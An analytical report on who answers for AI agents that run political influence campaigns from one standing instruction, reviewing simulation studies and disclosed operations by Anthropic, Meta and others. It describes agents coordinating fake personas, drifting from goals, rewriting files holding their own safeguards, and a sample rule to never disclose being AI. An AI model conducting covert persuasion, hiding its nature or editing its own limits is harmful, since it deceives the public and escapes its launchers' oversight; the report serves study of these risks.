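# Accountability for AI agents that run influence campaigns from a single instruction

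## What a persistent influence agent is and who stands behind it

A persistent influence agent is an AI system that works for days or weeks from a single instruction to change what people think or do. It has accounts and tools to act with, unlike a chatbot, and it can write its own posts, which the political bots of the 2010s needed people to do. Accountability for such a system means deciding which people and companies must answer for what it publishes. This is difficult mainly because several of them contribute to every post, and a post can be published without any of them having read it.

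### What one instruction can lead to

Suppose a campaign volunteer connects an agent to a social media account and types, "build support for candidate A until the vote". The instruction is not improper, and volunteers do the same work by hand at every election. The agent starts with posts about candidate A's programme. Its software records which posts draw replies. Those attacking candidate B do best, so the agent produces more of them. If its tools allow it to open more accounts, it can easily make A look popular by creating a dozen that pose as supportive neighbours. The volunteer neither requested nor prohibited any of this, and may have stopped checking the agent's posts by the third week.

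The volunteer is invented, but an experiment comes fairly close to the case. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network of 50 agents, each running on a large language model, the kind of AI that generates text. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a campaign hashtag. The other forty played ordinary users, half politically aligned with the campaign and half opposed. The researchers gave the ten no guidance on how to coordinate and varied only the information available to them. In the simplest condition, the ten shared a goal but had no list of their teammates, while in another they had the list. In the most elaborate condition, they also used a private channel every five rounds to review their engagement figures and agree on joint tactics.

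With more structure, the ten agents re-shared the same posts closer together in time, their messages grew more alike and the hashtag spread sooner. The list of teammates alone produced nearly as much coordination as the meetings did. The prompts described the task as an influence campaign, which the volunteer's sentence does not. The forty "ordinary users" were also language models, so the result is evidence about how agents organise themselves but does not show whether their posts would persuade a voter.

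### Agent, launcher, standing instruction, campaign

In this report, an agent is an AI model connected to tools and accounts, so that it acts as well as answers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as the degree to which a system acts directly in the world towards long-term goals, with little human intervention or specification of how to reach them. By that measure, a language model alone is not an agent. It becomes one through "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives it memory, tools and a way to plan. The launcher is the person or organisation that gives the agent its instruction and sets it running.

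A standing instruction is a goal or set of rules stored in a file that the agent rereads each time it runs. The documentation for OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, includes examples from ordinary commercial use. Its *Standing orders* describes such a file as a grant of "permanent operating authority", in which the owner sets out what the agent may do, what triggers it, which actions need approval and when it must stop and ask. In the sample file for social media, the owner reviews every post for the first 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval. The sample also contains the rule "Never identify as AI in public-facing content". The documentation advises owners to start with narrow authority and to check the logs weekly. An owner who gives an instruction as broad as "build support" is not following that advice.

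The launcher gives the agent something closer to a standing role than a single task. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees*, a commentary on the same software, compares the agent to a trustee, who has a continuous duty and may have to account to people who never authorised the arrangement. The comparison fits the agent's standing authority well, but it fails on the point that matters most for accountability, because a beneficiary can take a trustee to court and cannot do the same to an agent.

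An influence campaign is a coordinated effort to shift opinion or behaviour. The term covers election leaflets and public health advertising as well as propaganda. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses the narrower term "influence operations" for efforts intended to deceive, distort or covertly influence, typically while concealing their origin, sponsorship or coordination.

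### Open and covert campaigning

A campaign becomes covert when its operators hide who is behind it. Using an AI agent to campaign is not deceptive in itself. If candidate A's office runs an agent under the office's own name, and the profile states that software writes the posts, readers know whose message they are reading and can discount it accordingly.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, draws a similar line. Its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy forbids people to use inauthentic accounts to deceive others about the identity or origin of whoever the accounts represent, regardless of content or ideology. Meta reserves the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for sophisticated cases in which false identities are central to the operation and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. This policy would therefore prohibit a network of invented nurses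 who post only true statements about candidate A, but not a false statement on the candidate's own page.

An agent that runs many false personas misleads readers about how many people agree, as well as about who is speaking. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, regard this "synthetic consensus" as the most immediate harm from coordinated agents, because people adjust their opinions to what they think their peers believe. False personas also make accountability harder, because an investigator has to trace each one back to its owner separately, whereas every post from a single disclosed account carries the owner's name.

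Some cases fall in between. A company that followed OpenClaw's sample file would publish under its own brand, so readers would know the sponsor, but it would conceal that a machine wrote the posts. Meta's rule concerns the speaker's identity and does not obviously cover that kind of concealment.

### The parties in the chain

At least seven parties can have a part in a single post, although one person or company may fill several of the roles.

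| Party | In the candidate A example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Client | A donor who pays a consultant for online support | The money and the purpose |
| Launcher | The consultant, or the volunteer acting alone | The instruction, the agent's accounts and permissions, the end date |
| Model provider | The company whose AI model the agent calls | Who may use the model, and what the model refuses |
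| Maker of the agent software | The developers of the program that joins the model to its tools and files | The default settings, including when the software asks for approval |
| Agent host | A cloud company, or the consultant's own laptop | The machine on which the agent runs |
| Social platform | The site on which the posts appear | The accounts, the reach of the posts and their removal |
| Target | Voters, and candidate B if the posts attack B | Little beforehand; a complaint or a lawsuit afterwards |

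Most of these roles correspond to ones that Chan and colleagues distinguish: the user, the developer (including whoever builds the scaffolding), the deployer that serves the system to users, the compute provider, and the provider of any outside service the agent uses. They have no separate category for the client, an omission that matters in influence work. Anthropic found commercial firms that produce political content for whoever pays, which gives the client plausible deniability. In one such case, its investigators traced about 70 fabricated news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm which customers had commissioned the content.

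The chain can also be shorter than the one in the table. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer seeing or stopping the use. A launcher who runs one on a private computer takes over the work of the model provider and the agent host, leaving the platform as the only outside company with any control over the campaign. In September 2026 The Jerusalem Post relayed a New York Times investigation into groups in China, Iran and Israel that had already used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots on social media.

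### Four requirements for accountability

Political scientists usually start from the definition of accountability that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gives in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition because without them the actor is merely volunteering information.

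Bovens was writing about European officials and agencies, whose names and duties are on record. A false persona on a social network offers no such starting point, so somebody first has to establish who the actor is and what the actor did. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a formulation by the political scientist Olsen that includes this earlier work: accountability, on that account, involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" before anyone applies standards or sanctions. Put together, the two accounts yield four requirements for an influence agent:

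1. Identification: someone with a legitimate reason to ask can find out which person or organisation is behind the agent.
2. Attribution: evidence connects the particular act, such as a post or a false account, to that person or organisation.
3. Answerability: the person or organisation owes an explanation to a forum that can question and judge it.
4. Stopping and repair: someone can make them end the activity and make good the harm.

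The fourth goes further than Bovens's "consequences". He treats accountability as something that happens after the conduct is over. But an agent may still be posting while the forum deliberates, and a fine imposed after the vote doesn't remove any posts.

An accountability gap exists when others cannot identify anyone behind a harm, hold anyone responsible for it, or compel anyone to stop and repair it. This practical failure differs from the "responsibility gap" that some philosophers see, in which no human can fairly be blamed. Disclosure alone does not close an accountability gap. Bovens separates transparency from accountability because openness need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. For example, readers cannot learn whom to ask about a post from a label that only marks it as machine-written.

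The length of the chain makes accountability harder to assign. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) return to four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996, and two of them fit influence agents closely. One is "many hands", where several parties contribute to an outcome and each can point to the others. The other is the computer as scapegoat, where people blame a machine as if it were a moral actor, as the volunteer does by saying "the agent did that, not me." Cooper and colleagues also observe that the party who must answer need not be the one at fault. A society may designate someone because of their position, their money or their ability to explain what happened, so the model provider and the platform remain candidates even when the launcher wrote the instruction.

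### From scripted bots and troll farms to agents

Holding someone accountable for a bot first requires knowing who is behind it, and researchers could count scripted bots far more easily than they could name the owners. The Information Sciences Institute (2017), a research centre at the University of Southern California, described these bots as scripts that impersonate real people while operating automatically. Its researchers studied the online discussion of the 2016 US presidential election and classified about 400,000 of 2.8 million users as bots, nearly 15 percent, according to USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school. USC Today's *Millions of political tweets from fake accounts, USC study finds* reported that it was often impossible to determine who had created the bots, and that the possible creators ranged from governments and parties to single individuals with adequate resources.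 Platforms could delete such accounts, which their repetitive behaviour helped to give away, but deletion did not make anyone answer for the posts.

The people behind troll farms, which employ staff to run false accounts, were easier to identify because troll farms were workplaces. The best-known, the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, used hundreds of workers to run bots and fake accounts across several platforms, as Swed and Giemza describe in *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*. An organisation of that size has managers, payments and a building. In 2018 the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, announced charges over interference in the American political system. The defendants included the alleged financier, Yevgeny Prigozhin, and two companies he controlled, Voice of America reported, so prosecutors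 had traced the operation past its workers to its funding. Holding the defendants to account was harder, since an American court has no easy way to bring people in Russia to trial.

An influence campaign run by an agent needs little of the workplace that a human-staffed one does. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a single adversary can operate thousands of AI personas that adapt to replies and stay active around the clock, although they expect human operators to keep steering them in the near term. One person with one instruction file leaves fewer wage records and has fewer colleagues who might talk. The posts may also provide fewer clues. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) cites research in which AI-generated election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of the cases evaluated, and concludes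 that tools for flagging synthetic content are increasingly inadequate. That research covers only text, and investigators can also use account records and shared infrastructure. Even so, identifying who is behind a campaign becomes harder again, as it was with scripted bots.

A troll farm closes when the wages stop, whereas an agent needs only a machine and access to a model, and could go on posting after the person who launched it has lost interest. But a single shutdown ends work that might once have taken a whole department, provided that someone can find the right machine or account. Repair is harder to specify than stopping, because the harm may be hard to show. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation in which one percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, with no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. DiResta (2026), in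 *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats it as still unsettled whether AI-assisted foreign campaigns influence public opinion. If nobody can show that opinions changed, repair may amount to removing the posts and telling the people who read them where they came from.

Attribution is probably the requirement that a long-running agent makes hardest to meet. Investigators who found the owner of a scripted bot had in effect found the author of its posts, because someone had written or chosen the script. A troll farm's employees wrote its posts under orders. Finding the volunteer behind candidate A's agent tells investigators much less about who is responsible for what it posts. The volunteer wrote eight words, and the agent began attacking candidate B later, in response to which posts strangers replied to. A company had trained the model, and someone else had chosen the software's default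 settings. Even with a complete record, investigators could still have to argue about whether to attribute the attacks to the volunteer.

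## How one instruction turns into weeks of activity

A language model generates text when a program calls it, then stops. An agent can stay active for weeks because its software keeps calling the model, each time supplying the goal and a record of earlier work. The person who launches the agent has to act only once. What the agent publishes in the third week still depends on that first instruction, but also on hundreds of intermediate choices that no person made.

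### The loop that keeps an agent running

The loop needs a stored goal, a timer, a memory of earlier runs, accounts to act through, and feedback. When the timer starts a run, the software gives the model the goal, the notes from earlier runs, and anything new on the accounts, such as replies and engagement figures. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the agent adds the outcome to its notes. The next run begins with those notes, so a post that drew many replies on Monday can affect what the agent publishes on Tuesday.

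OpenClaw has a timer of this kind, which its developers call a heartbeat. By default it wakes the agent every 30 minutes, or every hour with some types of login to Anthropic's models, and it runs day and night unless the owner sets active hours. The default prompt instructs the model to read a checklist file and "follow it strictly". If the file does not exist, the run still goes ahead and the model decides what to do. The software also stores when each scheduled task last ran, so an ordinary restart does not reset the schedule.

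The developers' examples involve inboxes and calendars. A personal assistant that reported every half hour would be a nuisance, and by default the software delivers no message from these runs. The chat history also hides the heartbeat prompts, although the underlying transcript can still contain them. With the same settings, someone who launched a campaign would hear nothing about it unless they checked.

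### One decision and 10,080 posts

Suppose the volunteer's agent runs every 30 minutes for the last 21 days before the vote. That makes 48 runs a day and 1,008 in all. If the agent controls ten accounts and each posts once per run, one human decision produces 10,080 posts.

This figure is close to the maximum. On many runs an agent would find nothing worth posting, and an account that posted 48 times a day would attract attention. But even at a tenth of that rate, the volunteer's instruction would lead to about a thousand posts.

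A volunteer could in principle read all 10,080 posts. At 15 seconds each, this would take 42 hours, or two hours a day for three weeks. The 30-day review period in OpenClaw's sample file would cover the entire campaign. A volunteer who followed it would make 10,080 decisions instead of one, and would lose most of the labour savings the agent was supposed to provide.

### Where the launcher's intent thins out

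"Build support for candidate A until the vote" sets the goal and the end date but leaves the tactics to the agent, which can build support by explaining a programme, repeating a slogan or mocking an opponent. The agent also chooses which conversations to join, whom to answer and whom to criticise. The volunteer could have narrowed these choices with a longer instruction, for example by prohibiting attacks on candidate B.

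A longer instruction helps less if the agent can edit it. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the default file for an agent's character and limits, describes the model's files as its memory between sessions and instructs the model to update them. It ends with "This file is yours to evolve." The template also instructs the model to tell the user if it changes this file and to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for, but the model is allowed to rewrite the file that contains these safeguards.

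*Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) distinguishes four ways such files change: a person edits them, a person asks the agent to edit them, the agent edits them unprompted, or another program with sufficient access edits them. Because each edit may alter later behaviour, the paper recommends reassessing an agent as its files change, even if it was trustworthy before. An investigator who finds an offending rule in the file also needs the edit history to learn whether the launcher wrote it.

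An agent's behaviour can also shift while its instructions stay the same. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) defines "goal drift" as movement away from the original instructions caused by biases that build up in memory. Repeated summarising can distort memory, since each summary loses detail and may exaggerate what remains. In the candidate A example, a note that some voters dislike B's tax plan might become, after several rewrites, a note that voters dislike B. One of the paper's remedies is an unalterable log, which the software periodically uses to correct the agent's working memory. Investigators could also use this log to see what the agent actually encountered.

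Restoring the original instruction may not restore the original behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a run in which researchers reversed an agent's edits to its own instructions and found its output nearly as far from the starting point as before. The agent had kept 50 items of memory from the earlier phase, which may explain the result. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a single run and the full experiment had not yet been done, but it suggests that a launcher who wants to correct an agent should check its memory as well as its instructions.

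### The University of Southern California experiment

Orlando and colleagues, at the University of Southern California and two partner universities, tested how much of a campaign's organisation people have to supply. They gave ten campaign agents the same goal under three conditions. The simulation also included 40 ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users in the 2020 US election. All 50 agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. In every round, the agents saw a feed of recommended posts and could post, comment, re-share, follow other accounts or stay silent. In the published version of the study, the researchers ran each condition ten times, for 50 rounds each time.

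In the three conditions, agents had the goal alone, the goal and a list of teammates, or the list and regular strategy sessions. In each session, every agent made three proposals, and a separate coordinating agent returned the five most popular.

To measure coordination, the researchers treated comments and re-shares among the ten agents as a network. Density is the proportion of possible links that formed, and reciprocity is the proportion of those links that ran in both directions. They also compared how similar the agents' posts were in wording and how much of the same material pairs of agents re-shared. All the figures below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

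| Measure among the ten campaign agents | Goal only | Teammate list | List and strategy sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of their re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Density of links | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reciprocity of links | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of wording | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what pairs re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

On the network measures, the list did as well as the strategy sessions or slightly better. The sessions mattered more for content, where the list alone accounted for about a fifth of the total rise in similar wording and under half of the rise in overlapping re-shares. The researchers called the two conditions "nearly equivalent", which is a more accurate description of whom the agents supported than of what they promoted.

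The list itself probably does not explain all of the coordination either. The prompt in the teammate condition included the instructions that agents "must actively coordinate" with the accounts on the list and that coordination was "not optional". A person had therefore ordered the coordination and left only the method open. In the strategy sessions, even the method was not entirely the agents' own choice. The prompt for those sessions included an instruction to focus on message consistency, audience engagement and collaboration, and the agents settled on boosting successful posts, keeping messages consistent, replying to receptive outsiders, promoting one another and sharing key phrases.

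The goal-only condition is better evidence of what agents do without an order to work together. In that condition, 83 percent of the campaign agents' re-shares went to one another, and their posts scored 0.86 for similarity, against 0.63 for the ordinary agents. Some of this may be because the agents were ten copies of one model promoting the same hashtag, and the prompt told each one it was a state-sponsored operator in an orchestrated campaign. But someone reading the feed would have trouble telling these accounts from ten that had agreed to promote one another.

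Better coordination made campaign posts circulate more within the simulation. Ordinary agents re-shared the average campaign post 0.75 times in the goal-only condition, 1.02 times with the list and 1.19 times with the sessions. Comments per post hardly changed, and the audience did not become more diverse.

The researchers then ran a larger version for 300 rounds with 500 agents, including 100 campaigners. Links were far sparser, partly because each agent had only a 4 percent chance of acting in any round. Link density again rose, from 0.028 with the goal alone to 0.044 with the list and 0.048 with the sessions. Overlap in re-shares rose from 0.28 to 0.32 and then 0.40, so the sessions again increased agreement on what to promote more than the list did.

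These results depend on the model. Orlando and colleagues found that agents running on smaller models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), often struggled to write campaign posts that fitted the context. Riedl (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, likewise found strong coordination in several large models, while one with 8 billion parameters largely failed. Group size can also limit coordination. In an experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, covered in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, groups running on Llama 3 70B stopped reaching consensus at around 30 agents, whereas groups of 1,000 running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached it. Those models are at least two years old, so the limits are probably higher now.

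### Political personas on small models

If a campaign can run on a small open-weight model, it doesn't depend on a model provider that could refuse to take part. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether small models could maintain a political persona. Three of the four models had between 24 and 30 billion parameters, and the fourth was the version of Gemini Nano built into Google's Chrome browser.

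Each model played eight personas that ranged from far left to far right and differed in tone. The personas replied to 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. In one test they answered the original post, and in the other they answered the comment that the poster had picked as most convincing. The models produced 11,520 replies and never refused. They averaged around 4 on a five-point scale for matching the persona's style, tone and stance, and scores varied more by persona than by model.

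The personas became more extreme when they argued. Depending on the model, 42 to 64 percent of replies from far-left and far-right personas counted as strongly ideological when they answered the original post, compared with 69 to 85 percent when they answered a counter-argument, though the persona instructions were the same in both tests. Someone who approves a few sample posts and then leaves an agent to debate with strangers may therefore have approved something milder than what the agent goes on to publish.

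The study provides less evidence about persistence than the phrase "sustained" personas implies. Olejnik measured consistency across topics, using separate replies with a target length of about 300 characters. No persona had to remember what it had told someone the week before. One of the four language models under test also assigned all the scores, and no human raters checked them.

### IO Factory: whole campaigns in simulation

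A year later, *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) moved from single replies to complete campaigns. It used a simulated social platform with an audience of "civilians" and "operators" that ran public accounts for the campaign. A manager agent, which did not post, read reports on the campaign's progress and sent the operators private guidance that they used to choose their next actions.

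Olejnik's blog post *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* explains how people and agents divided the work. Before each run, people specified what the campaign should influence, in which direction, and within what limits. The agents then chose each action themselves. The manager could revise its guidance in response to measured results and send the campaign back to an earlier stage.

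People had designed those stages, however, so "fully autonomous" is accurate only for the choice of individual actions. The software took every campaign through ten phases, beginning with a study of the population and ending with an evaluation. It allowed only certain actions in each phase and checked every proposed action before it took effect. One phase, called "laundering", consisted of relaying campaign material through other sources. Someone who launched a campaign with comparable software could end up using that tactic without asking for it or knowing about it. The maker of the agent software would then bear more responsibility for the result than in the candidate A example.

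The team tested two designs, each with 13 pairs of runs. In each pair, 10,000 simulated civilians used the platform alone in one run and shared it with 1,000 operators in the other. The researchers subtracted the change in civilians' opinions in the first run from the change in the second, to avoid counting changes that happened without the operators. On a scale from 0 to 10, a campaign with two simultaneous goals raised support for eating insects by 0.132 and trust in Russia by 0.130. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336.

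A larger run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed that the software works at that size, but the evidence about opinion change comes from the smaller paired runs. The main experiments used Gemma 4 31B, another open-weight model.

### What a simulated audience can show

The opinion changes in IO Factory provide little evidence about persuasion, because the researchers decided in advance how opinions would move. When a civilian encountered a post, a language model rated the post's relevance, direction and persuasiveness, and how confident it was in the rating. The civilian's opinion then changed by the product of the post's direction and persuasiveness, the model's confidence, the civilian's trust in the source, a weight for that civilian, a discount for repetition and a fixed rate for the topic.

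Under this rule, a relevant post that the judging model rated persuasive automatically changed a civilian's opinion unless one of the other factors was zero. In the campaign against public institutions, about 90 percent of processed exposures changed a civilian's score, compared with roughly 30 percent for each of the other two topics. That difference, which comes from the judging model and the formula, probably explains part of the larger effect. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion".

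The audience in the Southern California experiment was less mechanical, since its members chose whether to re-share a post. But they ran on the same model as the campaigners, and how often a model re-shares text from another copy of itself is a poor guide to what a voter will do. The platform also had no moderators and suspended no accounts. Campaign agents made up a fifth of the population, which the researchers acknowledge is a higher proportion than in real operations.

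The evidence about coordination is stronger. The campaign agents in both experiments were the same kind of software that a launcher would use, and they actually re-shared each other's posts and changed tactics. Researchers can also rerun a simulation with the same population but no campaign, which nobody can do with an election. Luca Luceri, one of the Southern California researchers, told the university that such campaigns were "already technically possible" (Ballon, 2026, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*). The experiments support that statement for coordination without step-by-step direction. Luceri's further concern, that these campaigns could change people's beliefs, needs evidence from human audiences.

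### Has long-run autonomy arrived?

None of these experiments lasted as long as the 21-day example. The main Southern California runs had 50 rounds, equivalent to about one day of half-hourly heartbeats. The larger version had 300 rounds, but each agent had only a 4 percent chance of acting in each round, so it acted about 12 times. IO Factory covered a whole campaign in simulated steps, on a platform where no login expired and no moderator intervened. These designs could easily miss memory that slowly distorts over a thousand runs.

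Around January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, first author of the *Science* article on AI swarms, judged that full autonomy over long periods was still hard. In 2025, Olejnik had similarly described operations in which people approve the content as the current stage and fully autonomous ones as a medium-term prospect. By August 2026, both had co-authored IO Factory, whose agents planned, posted and adapted without anyone approving individual actions.

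IO Factory shows that part of Schroeder's judgement is out of date. An agent can now choose tactics and revise them in response to results without a person, at least within a framework that people have built. Only operations on real platforms can show whether an agent can keep this up for weeks as its accounts get suspended and users become suspicious.

Accountability becomes difficult well before an agent is fully autonomous. If the person who launched an agent returns once a week to replace a suspended account, Schroeder could fairly say that the agent depends on human help. That person is still running the campaign, but may not have read any of its posts.

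## Automated campaigns found on real platforms

By late 2026, AI companies, social platforms and journalists had documented more than a dozen influence campaigns in which software wrote or posted much of the material. Unlike the simulations, these campaigns faced account suspensions and readers who could ignore them. In most, people still chose the topics, approved drafts or started each session. No published case clearly shows an agent campaigning for weeks from one instruction without further human direction, though The New York Times has reported on Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns that may have come close.

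### A fake-news pipeline in Bangladesh

Of the nine influence operations that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, one in Bangladesh probably needed the least daily work. A single person in Gaibandha District used a program named "fake_news_3.py" to request material from Claude in batches of 15 headlines, three detailed but invented news stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches.

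The text passed through a series of cloud folders and became audio and video, and a second script scheduled the videos on YouTube. Anthropic says in one passage that they were scheduled a month ahead and in another that it was "months in advance". The person also intended the material for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, a party out of power since the uprising of July 2024.

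The person decided in advance which party to favour, whom to attack, how many items each batch should contain and how simple the language should be. Claude invented the stories. Anthropic describes the operation as semi-autonomous, with minimal human oversight, so the person may not have read many of the stories before they appeared. But the software published on a schedule, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it read replies or changed its tactics, as the agent in the candidate A example does.

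It is easier to decide who is responsible because the person asked for false news, received it, and wrote in internal messages that "no one knows the news is fake". Stopping the operation is harder because the person rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic's bans on those accounts do not remove videos already queued on YouTube. Anthropic could not identify all the channels that carried the output. It did not publicly name the person, and it found no proof that the Awami League had directed or paid for the work.

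### Missions stored in files

An operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, relied on a standing instruction much like the one in the candidate A example. One person maintained an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. Across hundreds of sessions, a master file gave the persona the same mission, to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally" through coordinated work in the region and on both sides of the Atlantic. The file also named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the work's intended recipients, and Anthropic linked the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence. A standing instruction can therefore help investigators as well as the launcher, since it may record the work's purpose and intended recipients in one place.

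The person ran five lines of work at once, including a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts, which the person also funded, and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The person used Claude to write testimony for two speakers at the United Nations Human Rights Council, on condition that neither speech mentioned the UAE. The work also included files on members of the European Parliament, on journalists, and on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

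Each of these jobs started from a current topic and produced a document for a particular reader. The mission stayed the same across sessions, but a person apparently still supplied the topics, and Anthropic does not describe the persona as running unattended. Someone may have started each of the hundreds of sessions that used the same file.

In another case, several people shared an agent. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and found that at least four of the people involved worked for media outlets of the group's political front. Each workspace on their platform had its own long-term memory files, where users stored banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. One user added the MEK's founding doctrine for others to reuse. These files let the agent keep producing content without a person directing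 each session.

The same operation also had a committee that approved content, and correctors who passed drafts up to managers. Because of the memory files, people didn't have to brief the agent every time, but staff still decided, at least formally, what to publish. An MEK manager who approved a post would find it hard to claim that the agent had acted alone.

It is less clear whether anyone approved the agent's private conversations. The operators had it read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it that it was now that person, and used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. To Anthropic's knowledge, the contacts did not know they were dealing with an AI-assisted account. A committee can delay an article for a day much more easily than a chat reply, and Anthropic's account does not establish whether the committee reviewed the chats. References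 to a contract and to the MEK's leadership suggested that the campaign was centrally directed, but Anthropic could not verify this.

In a Kenyan case, one person did the same kind of work without a stored mission. The person asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets, supplying the topic, talking points and hashtags each time, and told it to make them look like spontaneous public comment. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The person used the same template to promote retail brands.

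In the Kenyan operation, a person decided to produce each batch, and the work would have stopped when that person closed the session. Nobody could plausibly blame the software for the choice of message. But Anthropic does not know who the person is, whereas it traced the work in the much more automated UAE-linked case to a government. The degree of automation doesn't determine how easily investigators can find who launched a campaign, and one written by hand can leave just as large an accountability gap.

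### Firms that campaign for clients

When a firm runs a campaign, investigators may find out who launched it without learning who wanted it. LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind about 70 fake news sites, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It set up the sites' web addresses within ten weeks in mid-2025. Its software required Claude to return every article in the same format. Some articles were new, and others were real news stories that Claude had rewritten with a political slant.

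The slant of LKM's articles was a poor guide to who paid for them, because the agency had the same story rewritten in opposite political directions for different audiences. However, most of its 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo supported the Congolese government's position on mineral deals and on the conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic took this as a sign that one or more customers had a stake in that conflict, but it could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government had directed the work.

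BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to a platform that controlled about 1,000 fake accounts on X. The platform also ran a false news site called Malaysia Pulse and used electoral data to target voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies. A user could set how many artificial views each target should receive. The customer may be the launcher as well as the client, because whoever sets the targets decides what the accounts will do.

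Anthropic saw a request on the platform for one million artificial views on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister. The views would have benefited the prime minister, but the request doesn't show who ordered them. The company also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one. Claude refused parts of the work, including some involving a dossier of false allegations against an opposition politician.

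Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Israeli network that worked for several clients at once. Its operators set up pages and accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists in countries including France, Togo, Angola and Iran. Clusters of automated accounts then used AI to write relevant comments under those pages' posts, which made the posts look popular and extended their reach. The operators called the method "Mother-Child". People designed the main brands and chose a message for each country, and software automated the repetitive work of commenting.

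Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. It judged the network to be an influence-for-hire business and traced it to individuals in Israel, but did not name them or their clients. Contracts and payment records are the most likely to identify a client, and a platform or model provider would not normally hold either. Anthropic and Meta could therefore do their part of the investigation well and still not identify who commissioned the campaign.

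### How autonomous the campaigns were

Every covert network that Meta disclosed in its August report used generative AI. The uses ranged from a single profile photo to automated production of text, images and video, so this finding is only weak evidence of autonomy. Meta found operators experimenting with software that created and distributed content at scale, but it had not yet seen agentic AI "deployed extensively at scale" by those it tracks.

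On 18 September 2026, about three weeks after Meta's report, The New York Times described more advanced campaigns. The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) summarises its account. Groups in Iran, China and Israel had used freely available Chinese models to build hundreds of agents, which set up networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with political posts, and coordinated their messages. US officials and researchers called the campaigns relatively crude, but also among the first in which agents running on Chinese models carried out nearly the entire process. Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed actors and the Israeli ones to two private companies.

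The Iranian campaign closely resembles a network that Meta had already removed and had described in much less dramatic terms:

| | New York Times account, as The Express Tribune relayed it | Meta's account |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | Nearly 80,000 | About 79,400 on Instagram |
| False identities | Ordinary Americans in major cities | Activists, students and designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta |
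| Content | Memes and criticism of the Republican Party | Memes, anti-Republican views, immigration, the Israel-Palestine conflict |
| Contact with real people | Tagged journalists and politicians | Tagged journalists and politicians to seek collaborations |
| Role of AI | Agents did nearly all the work | Operators used AI to make some of the content |

The two reports very probably describe the same network, or overlapping parts of one. Meta removed only 35 accounts, which a small team could have run by hand. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), which drew on a briefing from Meta, also attributes the work to human operators who used AI for some of the content, and describes the tactics as not especially novel.

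Both descriptions could be accurate. Investigators tend to call whoever controls a network its "operators", however much software those people use. Meta can observe what accounts do and where they connect from, but it would have no record of an open-weight model running on a computer in Iran. US intelligence agencies also investigated and may hold files from such a computer, though there is no mention of any in either summary of the newspaper's story. Agents may have run nearly everything, but that claim remains unproven because it rests mainly on officials who are not named in the summaries.

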